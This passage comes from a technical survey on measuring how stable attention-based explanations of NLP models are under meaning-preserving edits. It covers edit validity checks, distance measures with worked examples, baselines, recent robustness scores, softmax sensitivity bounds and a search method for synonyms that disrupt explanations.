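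In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on sentences with a deliberately altered meaning and counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did. This happened for 31% of antonyms, 29% of negations, 21% of role swaps and 10% of deletions. Exchanging an origin and a destination is a role swap, so an embedding check could easily accept that contrast edit as a paraphrase. Li and colleagues filter their own sentences with an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In a true paraphrase, each sentence should follow from the other. But the entailment model Frias tried did well on one set of rewritten instructions and was near chance on another, so a tester should compare its predictions with human judgments on some of the actual edits.

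Fluency checks often use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For most types of edit, Chataigner and colleagues rejected any whose perplexity was at least 2.5 times the original's. This excluded a rephrasing that people had accepted, in which an "argument" that was "getting really heated" became a "dispute" that was "turning quite fiery". Bad edits can also pass, because a fluent sentence can differ in meaning from the original. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within sentences, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?", and kept the results that a language model rated nearly as likely as the originals. Judges then decided that 67% of the pairs from one source and 88% from another were not paraphrases.

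A grammar checker would pass that swap as well. It would also flag many original ATIS requests, which have no capitals or punctuation, so only errors introduced by the edit should count. Morris and colleagues compared errors before and after editing and found that half of one program's edits added some. When they tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, that program's success at fooling classifiers fell from over 80% to under 20%, because much of it had depended on edits that people would not accept.

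### Differences that valid edits can hide

An edit that passes all these checks can still shift attention, for example because it uses a rare slot value. ATIS has a vocabulary of only 939 words, and Reykjavik is unlikely to be among them. BERT's pretraining text will have included the name, but the slot-filling model would not have been trained on it as an arrival city. A change in the attention display might then be due to the unfamiliar name. It is safer to take replacements from the training data, choose ones about as common as the original, and keep unseen values in a separate group.

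The number of tokens matters too. Suppose a model gives all 11 words of the Columbus request the same weight, 1/11 or 0.091. If "new york" replaces "indianapolis", each of the 12 words gets 0.083, and the destination's total nearly doubles to 0.167, even though the model still treats every word alike. The same can happen with a long one-word name if the model splits it into several tokens. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) tested gradient-based importance scores and averaged them over each word's tokens. Adding up attention weights keeps the total across the input at 1, but it gives higher totals to words with more tokens. Replacing a value with one that has the same number of tokens avoids the problem.

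Rephrasing usually changes length and word order, and position can matter a lot. In *NATURE*, adding a phrase such as "okay so" to the start of ATIS requests barely affected the BERT-based model, which still got 85.8% completely right. Adding a phrase such as "if you can" to the end lowered this to 54.1%. *NATURE* takes the drop as a sign that models use token positions as clues. Two extra edits help separate the effects of order and length from the effect of new vocabulary. One puts the original 11 words in a new order, as in "i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis monday morning". The other adds a filler at the start, which changes the length but keeps the rest in order. If the attention weights shift as much after these edits as after a full rephrasing, the new vocabulary probably isn't responsible.

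In a generative model, the destination can attend to the origin in "from columbus to indianapolis" but not in "to indianapolis from columbus", where the origin comes later. The attention map therefore has to change even though the meaning stays the same. Testers of these models should either keep the cities in the same order or treat reordering as a separate condition.

### Who or what writes the edits

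Rules work well for changing slot values, language models for rephrasing, and people for writing contrast edits. Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can write some 1,000 good contrast examples in about a week for many common datasets, though the effort varies greatly. They argue that automation is hard because a program that can reliably change the correct answer usually has to be able to do the task already. Slot filling is a partial exception because its labels mark the origin and the destination, so a simple rule can swap them.

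Templates take the least work. Ribeiro and colleagues leave gaps in a sentence and fill them from lists in every combination. With 7 days and 20 cities, "{day} morning i would like to fly from {city} to {city}" produces 2,660 requests in which the two cities differ. But they all share one sentence pattern, so they provide little evidence about other phrasings.

Synonym rules are less dependable. Atmakuri and colleagues first used WordNet, a dictionary-like database that lists a word's senses together, which turned "doing last year's taxes" into "doing endure year's taxes". Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which an "artful" film becomes "disingenous". They could find valid synonyms for only 16% to 18% of the words in two datasets, so a synonym test can't cover most of the vocabulary. Another method hides the word and uses BERT to predict replacements from the context, but the predictions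 don't take the original word into account. In *NATURE*, the candidates for "quickly" included both "fast" and "slow". Filtering by part of speech would not remove every antonym. Ribeiro and colleagues have a person sort the suggestions for "I really ___ the flight", which include both "enjoyed" and "regret".

Large language models can rewrite whole sentences, but how well they do it depends on the type of edit. Chataigner and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now superseded. The share of valid paraphrases ranged from 33% when GPT-4o switched between active and passive voice to 92% when it made sentences more formal. Many of the invalid ones only failed to follow the instruction, for example by changing an extra word. By their breakdown of errors, roughly 21% of GPT-4o's voice changes altered the meaning, compared with 2% of its formal rewrites. Preposition edits need special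 care in slot filling, where "from" and "to" often decide the label. In one of their preposition edits, a candidate "for a software company" became a candidate "from a software company".

Later work adds more filtering. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt to generate five versions that preserve the meaning and avoid negations, and excludes the few invalid cases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) discards paraphrases that share too many words with the original, then checks meaning in two stages. People judged whether both questions in about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing, with 92% to 98% agreement across datasets. These figures are much more encouraging than those for voice changes, partly because a free paraphrase doesn't have to follow a particular grammatical instruction.

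A language model used as the judge also makes errors. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that such judges often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles, and often missed differences in capitals and final punctuation. Even final punctuation can affect a model's accuracy. In *NATURE*, adding or removing a final punctuation mark cut the BERT-based model's rate of completely correct ATIS requests from 86.2% to 42.8%.

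Testers also need a rule for requests with no acceptable paraphrase. Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy over a whole dataset. In an attention test, however, the two displays would then be identical, and the requests that are hardest to rephrase would get perfect scores. The tester should therefore drop these pairs and report how many there were.

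## Measuring how far the attention moved

A pair of requests that passes these checks gives the tester two lists of attention weights. Most measures compare the lists entry by entry, so each entry has to correspond to the same part of the request in both. An edit often breaks this match, because the second list may be longer or may have the destination in a different position. Even when the lists line up, a distance of 0.14 is hard to interpret unless the tester knows what distance to expect between inputs that should get different attention.

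### Lining up the two lists

Each comparison should use the same part of the model, such as one head or the table for one slot type, and the row for the same role. When "boston" replaces "new york", the destination has one row instead of two. The tester can average the rows for "new" and "york" and compare the result with the row for "boston". Each row sums to 1, so the average does too.

The columns for a word's tokens need to be added instead. If a model splits "Youtube" into "You" and "tube", with weights of 0.12 and 0.10, the whole word has a weight of 0.22. Adding favours words with many tokens, as in the earlier "new york" example. To remove that effect, a tester can average the weights of each word's tokens and then renormalise by dividing every entry by the sum of the entries, so that they add up to 1 again.

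BERT also puts a marker token at the start and end of every input, and these can take a large share of the attention. The tester can keep them as separate entries or drop them and renormalise the other weights. If the markers are kept and have 80% of the weight in both versions, moving 14% of the words' weight from some words to others moves only 2.8% of the total. But dropping the markers hides any change in their share. If it rises from 40% to 80% while the words keep their proportions, the renormalised lists are identical. If the display leaves the markers out, the renormalised weights are the right ones to test because the reader sees those, but the tester should report the markers' share as well.

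The remaining step is to match the words. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Perturbations Propagate* when they compared GPT-2's internal representations of edited texts. Typos and replaced words changed how the text split into tokens, so the researchers cut every input to 128 tokens. They point out that this makes the arrays the same size but doesn't make the tokens correspond. For an experiment that depended on exact positions, they used only edits that kept the number of tokens the same. For attention, they measured the change in entropy, which needs no matching but doesn't show which tokens have the weight.

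When the edit changes a slot value, the simplest solution is to match by slot role. The tester merges each slot value into one entry named after its slot type, so "los angeles" and "boston" both become "origin". Each word outside the slots is matched to the same word in the other version.

If the edit rephrases the whole sentence, the tester has to align the words of the two versions, either by hand or with a program that pairs words of the same meaning. When "monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis" becomes "i need a flight to indianapolis from columbus on monday morning", "fly" is paired with "flight" and "would like" with "need", but "a" and "on" have no match. The tester can give an unmatched word a weight of zero in the other version, or drop it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Suppose someone adds "can you" to the start of a request, and the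 two words take 8% of the weight while the others keep their proportions. Using zeros gives a shift of 8% of the weight, and dropping the words gives no shift. Both methods are defensible, since the first counts any attention to the new words as a change in the explanation, while the second tests only whether the original words kept their relative importance.

Optimal transport avoids a strict pairing. It treats the weights as piles of sand and finds the cheapest way to turn one arrangement into the other. Write pᵢ for the weight of word i in the original, qⱼ for the weight of word j in the edited version, and cᵢⱼ for the cost of moving a unit of weight from i to j. The method chooses amounts Tᵢⱼ, none of them negative, that make the total cost as small as possible:

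minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = pᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = qⱼ

The cost of moving weight between two words is usually the distance between their embeddings, so moving it from "fly" to "flight" adds little to the total. Moving it from "columbus" to "indianapolis" may also add little, because city names have similar embeddings, but a slot-filling test needs to detect this shift from the origin to the destination. If that move had a cost of 0.1 per unit and a move from "columbus" to "fly" had a cost of 0.8, shifting 0.40 of the weight would count as 0.04 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. For slot filling, it is therefore safer to match the slots by role, assign a high cost to any move between different slots, and use optimal transport only for the other words.

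### The measures and a worked example

Suppose a model gives these attention weights to "Play some rock music on Youtube" and to the same request with "jazz" in place of "rock" and "Spotify" in place of "Youtube". The numbers are invented, and the words in the two requests are already matched.

| | Play | some | rock / jazz | music | on | Youtube / Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
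| Edited, q | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.06 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here it is ½ × 0.28 = 0.14, which means that 14% of the weight moved from some words to others. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists that put their weight on entirely different words. (It is also the optimal transport cost when a move between matched words costs 0 and any other move costs 1.)

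Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each list with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

A word with zero weight in one list adds nothing to that list's sum. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so a tester has to state the base. The example gives 0.012, which is under 2% of the maximum even though 14% of the weight moved, because small shifts produce very small divergences. Some researchers take the square root, which here is 0.11, or 13% of its own maximum. The divergence also depends on how much weight each word had to begin with. The shift of 0.08 on the genre word contributes slightly more than the shift of 0.10 on "on", which has more weight.

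Pearson correlation measures whether words with above-average weight in one list also have above-average weight in the other:

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)²)

With n words, the averages p̄ and q̄ are both 1/n. The correlation in the example is 0.74. Flattening the weights evenly doesn't lower the correlation. If every weight in the original moved halfway to 1/6, the total variation distance would be 0.11, nearly as large as in the example, but the correlation would be 1.

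Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the words' ranks. Without ties, it reduces to 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the change in a word's rank. In the example, "on" and the service name swap first and second place, and "music" and the genre word swap third and fourth. Four words move by one rank, so the result is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Every rank counts equally, so in a long input the result may depend mostly on words with very little weight, whose order can change after a tiny shift.

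Top-k overlap is the share of the k heaviest words that the two lists have in common. In the example, the top-2 overlap is 100%, because "on" and the service name are the two heaviest words in both. The top-3 overlap is 67%, because "jazz" replaces "music". Some researchers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both top-k sets. For the top 3, that is two out of four, or 50%. k should suit the length of the input. Any two sets of five words from a six-word request share at least four, so their Jaccard index can't fall below 67%.

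| Measure | Example | Identical lists | Furthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.012 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.74 | 1 | −1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.89 | 1 | −1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Same top word | No | Yes | No |

A researcher could report that this edit left the explanation unchanged, based on top-2 overlap, or that it changed the explanation, based on the top word. A display that highlights one word would show "on" before the edit and "Spotify" afterwards. Cosine similarity is much higher than Pearson correlation here, though the formulas differ only in that Pearson subtracts each list's average first. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated lists tend to have a fairly high cosine similarity.

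Such disagreements also occur in real data. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, applied four measures to explanations of classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. For one classifier, the median rank correlation was 0.97 and the median cosine similarity was 0.997, but the median top-5 Jaccard index was 0.67, meaning that one of the top five features had typically changed. These explanations came from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, rather than from attention, but the measures can disagree in the same way for any list of scores.

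Total variation distance is probably the best main measure for attention because it has a plain meaning and a fixed range. Pearson correlation is a useful addition because flattening doesn't affect it. In a top-k measure, k should match the number of words the display emphasizes. The tester should choose all of these measures before seeing the results.

### Dividing by the size of the edit

A shift of 0.14 is more worrying after one synonym than after a complete rewrite. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text. Their measure is a version for text of the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had used for images and tables:

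k(s) = max over s̃ in N(s) of d[A(s̃), A(s)] / dₛ(s̃, s)

Here A(s) is the explanation of text s, and N(s) contains the nearby texts. Only edited texts s̃ with the same predicted class as s count. A high k(s) means low robustness, and a dataset's score is the average k(s) over its texts. The method covers attention and two gradient-based methods.

The numerator converts the Pearson correlation r into a distance, d = 1 − (1 + r)/2, which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Ivankay and colleagues chose correlation because people mostly care about the relative importance of words. One of their denominators converts the cosine similarity c of the two sentences' embeddings into a distance in the same way, dₛ = 1 − (1 + c)/2.

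In the music example, r = 0.74 gives an explanation distance of 0.129. If the sentence embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.94, the text distance is 0.03 and the ratio is about 4.3. k is defined as the largest such ratio over all nearby texts, and this is the ratio for only one edit, so k for this request is at least 4.3 and may be much higher.

Nobody can check every nearby text, so Ivankay and colleagues search for a worst-case edit. Their program blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the explanation. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it has a small language model suggest replacements, and it keeps a replacement if the predicted class stays the same and the explanation moves further than before. The program therefore looks for the largest numerator, not the largest ratio, and could miss a gentler edit with a higher ratio. A low result may also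 mean only that the search was too weak to find a worse edit.

The denominator causes more trouble, because small errors in it have large effects. With a text distance of 0.01 instead of 0.03, the music example would have a ratio of 12.9, and with 0.06 it would have 2.1. In one of the cases that Ivankay and colleagues print, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The sentences are so similar, at 0.98 on a scale where 1 is identical, that the ratio reaches 30. (The word scores in that case can be negative, so they are not attention weights.)

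The reversed drug instruction in Frias's tests had an embedding similarity of 0.96, which gives a text distance of only 0.02. Dividing by it would give a terrible score to an explanation that rightly changed. Ivankay and colleagues offer a second denominator, the relative increase in perplexity, but it is zero or negative when the edited text is at least as fluent as the original, which makes the ratio meaningless. They also count added grammatical errors. None of these measures replaces a check that the edit preserves meaning, and testers should report both parts of the ratio along with the ratio itself.

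### Reference comparisons

If the attention patterns for unrelated requests are typically 0.56 apart, an edit that moves the attention by 0.14 moves it a quarter as far as switching to an unrelated request would. If they are typically only 0.16 apart, the display hardly depends on the request, so it should be expected to stay stable under small edits.

Unrelated requests don't have matching words, so the tester has to group the weights more coarsely, for example into the displayed slot, each other slot type, and all the words outside slots. The edited pairs need the same grouping for this comparison, because merging entries can only reduce the total variation distance. Choosing requests with the same slot types and similar lengths also helps, since the reference distance may otherwise be large just because one request is longer.

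Comparing slot types needs no matching. The tester takes one request and compares the table for music genre with the table for the streaming service. If the two are only 0.14 apart, an edit that moves the genre table by 0.14 changes it as much as switching to the other slot type would. Gunaratna and colleagues could easily have made this comparison, since their model computes every table for every request.

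An untrained model with the same architecture has random parameters, so any stability in its attention comes from the architecture and the words the two requests share, not from learning. Its attention may look very stable, because small random parameters tend to produce scores near zero and therefore nearly equal weights. The trained model's stability means little unless its attention is about as stable as the untrained model's and much more concentrated.

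Retraining the model with a new random seed shows how far the attention moves when the input doesn't change. If two equally accurate copies are 0.20 apart on the same request, a shift of 0.14 after an edit is unremarkable. A reader may also wonder why either copy's attention should count as the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a small test of this kind with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It ranks tokens by the average attention they receive from all heads and layers. Across fine-tuned copies, the order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens. The paper calls this preliminary. It also describes ten copies made by adding random noise to the attention parameters, which takes less computation than retraining but only imitates it.

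Worst-case edits need their own baseline, because replacing many words will disturb almost anything. Chan and colleagues paired each replacement their search made with a random replacement at the same position. They used these pairs to compare outputs and internal representations, but the same control would work for attention. If random words move the attention as far as the chosen ones do, the search was no more effective than random replacement.

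Under uniform attention, every word always gets the same weight. Any edit that keeps the number of words the same therefore produces a distance of zero, so the display is perfectly robust even though it explains nothing. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) make this point mathematically in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They consider the minimum entropy of an attention layer, which measures how concentrated its weights can become. The closer this minimum is to the entropy of uniform attention, the less an edit can move the weights, and if the two are equal, an edit can't move them at all.

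Nearly uniform attention gets most of the same advantage. If both lists in the music example moved nine tenths of the way towards equal weights, the total variation distance between them would fall from 0.14 to 0.014. The Pearson and rank correlations would not change, which is a good reason to report one of them alongside the distance. The tester should also report the entropy, so that readers can see whether the attention is stable only because it is nearly uniform.

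### A random matrix that scored almost as well

*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022) presents a model that predicts whether a particular Reddit user would find someone's behaviour acceptable. The model represents each user by their earlier comments, six for each of 20 topics, and learns attention weights over them. The explanation is thus a ranking of these comments. Editing the description of the behaviour doesn't change the comments, so the rankings before and after the edit can be compared without first matching their items.

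Lee and Goldwasser edited the descriptions and found that the comments kept the same order of attention for 72.32% of the edited inputs. They conclude that the model learns consistent attention weights for similar inputs. The figure looks impressive by itself, because six comments can appear in 720 different orders and two random orders would almost never match.

But they also built a version that replaced the user's comments with a randomly initialised matrix, and there the order stayed the same in 67.96% of cases. This version's attention can't show which of the user's comments mattered, because the model never receives them, yet it is only 4.36 percentage points less consistent. The table gives no measure of spread, so it is hard to know whether even that difference is real. Most of the consistency evidently doesn't depend on what the user wrote.

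A third version scored 71.15%, but it isn't clear what this figure measures. Lee and Goldwasser describe this version as treating all comments equally, without assigning or learning attention weights, and equal weights have no order that an edit could preserve or disturb.

The edits were of three kinds, and they weren't all expected to affect attention in the same way. Some changed gendered words ("my mom" to "my dad"), some rephrased the description, and some replaced it with an abstract principle, such as "honesty is more important than relationships" for revealing a secret. The last kind is closer to a contrast edit, and Lee and Goldwasser report with approval that the order of attention changed for the abstract versions and that predictions improved. A perfect score would therefore have been a bad sign, and a single percentage for all three kinds can't show whether the order changed for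 the right edits.

Another of Lee and Goldwasser's measures separated the models better. The full model also puts attention weights on general moral rules, and they checked whether the most heavily weighted rule agreed with the prediction. It did in 56.25% of cases for the full model and 42.19% with the random matrix. This tests whether the attention fits the output, which stability under edits doesn't measure.

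### Scores proposed in 2026

Several papers from 2026 propose or apply robustness scores, but few of them test attention, and those that do mostly use images. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested five attention-based methods on an image transformer, including the last layer's weights, an average over layers, and two methods that trace attention through all the layers. They scale each explanation e(x) to length 1 and search for the small change to the image that moves it furthest:

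R = max ‖ e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖ ‖ − γ‖l − l′‖

The last term subtracts a penalty, with strength γ, for changes in the model's log-probabilities l, so the search favours images that leave the model's output much the same. Without the penalty, the music example would score 0.32. The maximum for attention weights is about 1.41, because lists without negative numbers can't point in opposite directions. The search doesn't work on text, since it makes tiny changes to pixels. The mathematical argument also assumes inputs of fixed length.

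*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests attention rollout, a method that traces attention through the layers, on image transformers. On one of them, rollout's maximum sensitivity was only 0.090, which is very stable, but its maps were nearly flat and did not highlight any part of the image. The stability score alone would have been misleading.

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input is changed by up to a given distance. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, estimates it by adding random noise to the input N times and taking the largest change. It defines average sensitivity as the mean change over the same samples. A maximum from random samples is usually smaller than the true worst case and tends to grow with N, so when the measure is used for text, every request should have the same number of edited versions.

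The flip rate that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* would be the easiest score to apply to attention in text. It is the share of inputs whose most important word changes after an edit, so the music example would count as a flip. They also report it separately for inputs whose predicted label stayed the same, as the definition of robustness requires. They tested models from BERT to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but they produced their explanations by removing words or otherwise altering the input and measuring the effect on the output. They excluded attention because companies often reach a model through an interface that returns only its outputs. Attention can't be tested on many of the strongest current models for the same reason.

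As written, the flip rate compares the position of the top word in each input, so deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even if the same word stayed on top. Matching the words between the two inputs first would avoid this. The flip rate also counts it as a complete failure when the top two words' weights change from 0.31 and 0.30 to 0.30 and 0.31, so it should be reported with a distance measure.

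*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Index, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and those produced after small changes. Separate versions of the index cover input noise, duplicated features, retraining or further training, shifts in the data, and the passage of time. The researchers suggest that the index would also work for attention, but their main experiments apply SHAP, gradient-based scores and other methods to brain recordings, movement sensor data, electricity demand and images.

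The index depends heavily on the choice of distance. For the music example, it is 0.88 with total variation distance and 0.99 with Jensen-Shannon divergence. Two attention lists with no words in common would still score 0.50 and 0.59 respectively, so a score of 0.6 might seem moderate but be close to the worst possible. One published value of Δ, −0.2885, can't be right because Δ is an average of distances that are never negative.

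Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constant explanation gets a perfect index of 1. They used different explanations to select features for a simple predictive model. The features selected with the constant explanation accounted for none of the variation in the outcome, while those selected with a gradient-based explanation accounted for 87%, even though that explanation scored only 0.21 for stability over time. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their result makes "necessary" look too strong, at least for stability over time, because the unstable explanation was far more useful.

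In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the Explanation Stability Score as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP explanations of inputs with the same label. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how an explanation changes when its input is edited. Two film reviews may be positive for quite different reasons, and the method doesn't match the words of one to the words of the other. Even when the researchers score paraphrased reviews, they compare the paraphrases with each other, not with their originals. For BERT on short film reviews, the score fell from 0.110 on the originals to 0.095 on the paraphrases. For DistilBERT it was already below 0.01 on the originals and had almost no room to fall, which may be why the paper concludes that DistilBERT's explanations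 are more robust. With attention weights and matched words, the same calculation could serve as a reference comparison between unrelated inputs.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs each explanation method 50 times on the same input. Its k-stability score is the number of top features whose scores stay clearly apart across the runs, so that their order can be trusted. The paper tests SHAP and two other methods on tabular data, all of which can give different results on each run. A model's attention weights are normally the same on every run, so attention would get a perfect score regardless of how it responds to edits. To make the score useful for attention, a tester could replace the repeated runs with meaning-preserving edits of the input or retrained copies of the model. The score would then be the number of top words that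 keep their order, which is easier to explain than a correlation.

Tolay uses four separate measures, and the study's way of averaging them is worth copying. Edits of the same input tend to succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent evidence. Tolay first averages over the edits of each input, then calculates the uncertainty by resampling the inputs. With six edits to each of 20 requests, as in the test by Gunaratna and colleagues, the sample size is 20 requests, not 120 edits. The method of summarizing can change the result a lot. For one classifier, the median change in the size of the scores was 0.04 over all pairs, but the average over inputs was 0.16, because the explanations of some inputs moved much further than in the typical pair.

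## What the tests have found

A small edit to the input can change attention weights substantially. In the published tests, edits that a program selects to change the weights have a larger effect than random substitutions, and some kinds of attention are more stable than others. Part of the reason is the attention formula.

### Why attention can move

Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and an edit raises the second word's score by 0.7 without changing the other two scores. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the second word's term roughly doubles (e^0.7 is about 2.01). Dividing by the new total gives weights of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The total variation distance between the old and new weights is 0.16, and a display that highlights only the top word would switch from the first word to the second. A rise of about 0.51 would have produced a tie. If the top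 two weights had started at 0.31 and 0.30, a rise of about 0.03 would have produced one.

A change of 0.7 in an attention score isn't extreme, because scores have a standard deviation of 1 under the assumptions behind the division by √dₖ. BERT's keys have 64 entries, so a dot product would have to change by √64 × 0.7 = 5.6 before that division to change the score by 0.7.

The softmax also limits how far the weights can go. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the weights move at most half as far as the scores. With absolute changes added up, this means:

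Σᵢ |w′ᵢ − wᵢ| ≤ ½ Σᵢ |s′ᵢ − sᵢ|

Total variation distance is half the left-hand side, so it can't exceed a quarter of the total change in scores. In the example, the limit is 0.175 and the actual distance is 0.163. Nair reports that experiments on GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, support the figure of one half.

Some sets of weights are easier to move than others. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives an exact measure of this:

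θ(p) = 4 max p(S)(1 − p(S))

Here S can be any group of tokens, and p(S) is the group's combined weight. If every score may rise or fall by a small amount ε, the largest possible total variation distance is about θε/2. The maximum value of θ is 1, which it reaches when the tokens can be split into two groups of equal weight. This is possible with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so changing every score by 0.1 can move 5% of the weight. If one token has a weight of 0.95, θ is 0.19, and the same changes can move just under 1%.

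Equal weights on an even number of tokens also give θ = 1, so uniform weights move as easily as any others once the scores change. Nearly uniform attention can still be very robust to edits, as noted earlier, but only if something keeps the scores close together.

Attention has to be highly concentrated before its sensitivity falls much. Emadi followed three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters through early training. The largest attention weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 on average, but at least half of the sampled rows in every sampled layer stayed close to maximum sensitivity.

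One edit usually changes many attention scores. When "columbus" becomes "denver", BERT's first layer receives one new word vector. In the rows for the other words, only the score of the new word changes. In the row for "denver", every score changes because the query is new. The layer then mixes the new word's value into the vectors of the other words, so every query and key can differ from the second layer onwards. By the last layer, the unedited word "indianapolis" also has a different vector. In a generative model, only the edited word and the tokens after it can change.

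### How fast a layer can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the usual dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be any size. In their simplest case, each token is a single number and the score is a product of two tokens.

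If the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all 0, so each token gets a third of the weight and the output is their average, 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, its weights become 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output rises to about 5.8. If the other tokens were 100 and −100, the same change would put almost all the weight on the token 100, and the output would jump to about 100. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes the ratio of the change in output to the change in input arbitrarily large. The theorem concerns the layer's output, but in this example the output jumps because the attention weights change sharply.

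Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep the vectors within a fixed range. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, with vectors limited in this way, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention, which bounds its sensitivity to input changes, grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. They also computed the sensitivity of real layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, sensitivity grew roughly as the fourth root of n, so a passage ten times as long made a layer about 1.8 times as sensitive. Inputs constructed to be difficult produced the √n rate, at which the same increase in length makes a layer about 3.2 times as sensitive. In the pretrained GPT-2, sensitivity could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages had larger vectors.

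Explanations of longer requests are not necessarily less stable. Castin and colleagues combine the changes across all tokens, whereas Emadi looks only at the worst-affected token and obtains a limit that doesn't depend explicitly on length. Emadi's approach is closer to a display that shows one row. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a limit that depends on how the attention weights are distributed, and propose a training penalty to lower it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, confirms that dot-product attention has a limit near any given input but usually none that holds for all inputs.

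These results mostly describe a layer's output, and they use distances between vectors. Replacing "fly" with "travel" moves the input vector by an amount that depends on the model. The theory therefore explains why attention can change, but measuring how much it changes requires an experiment.

### A search for disruptive synonyms

The ratio k, which divides the change in an explanation by the change in the text, came from a research group that had already built one program for finding worst-case edits. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, describe this earlier program, TextExplanationFooler. It needs the model's outputs and explanations but no other access to the model, and it works as follows:

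1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how far the explanation moves. Rank the words by this effect.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping very common words such as "the". Find its 15 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings designed to place synonyms together, and discard any with a different part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the text. Keep it if the predicted class stays the same and the explanation is further from the original than in any version so far.
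4. Go on to the next word, and stop when the share of replaced words reaches a set limit. The researchers varied this limit up to 40%.

The researchers measured the distance between explanations with Pearson correlation and also reported rank correlations and top-k overlap. The five datasets were news articles sorted by topic, two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews sorted by star rating, and a set of reliable and unreliable news articles. Four of the six classifiers used attention: a recurrent network with a single attention layer, and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The researchers also tested two gradient-based explanation methods on all six classifiers.

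A comparison test replaced randomly chosen words with randomly chosen synonyms, using the same synonym lists and filters. Two further versions randomised only the choice of word or only the choice of synonym.

| Version | Order of words | Choice of synonym | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | Most influential first | Most disruptive | Largest |
| Random order | Random | Most disruptive | Slightly smaller |
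| Random synonym | Most influential first | Random | Slightly larger than with random edits |
| Random edits | Random | Random | Smallest |

The full search beat random edits for every dataset, model and explanation method, including attention. One of the two cases plotted for this comparison is the recurrent network's attention on news articles.

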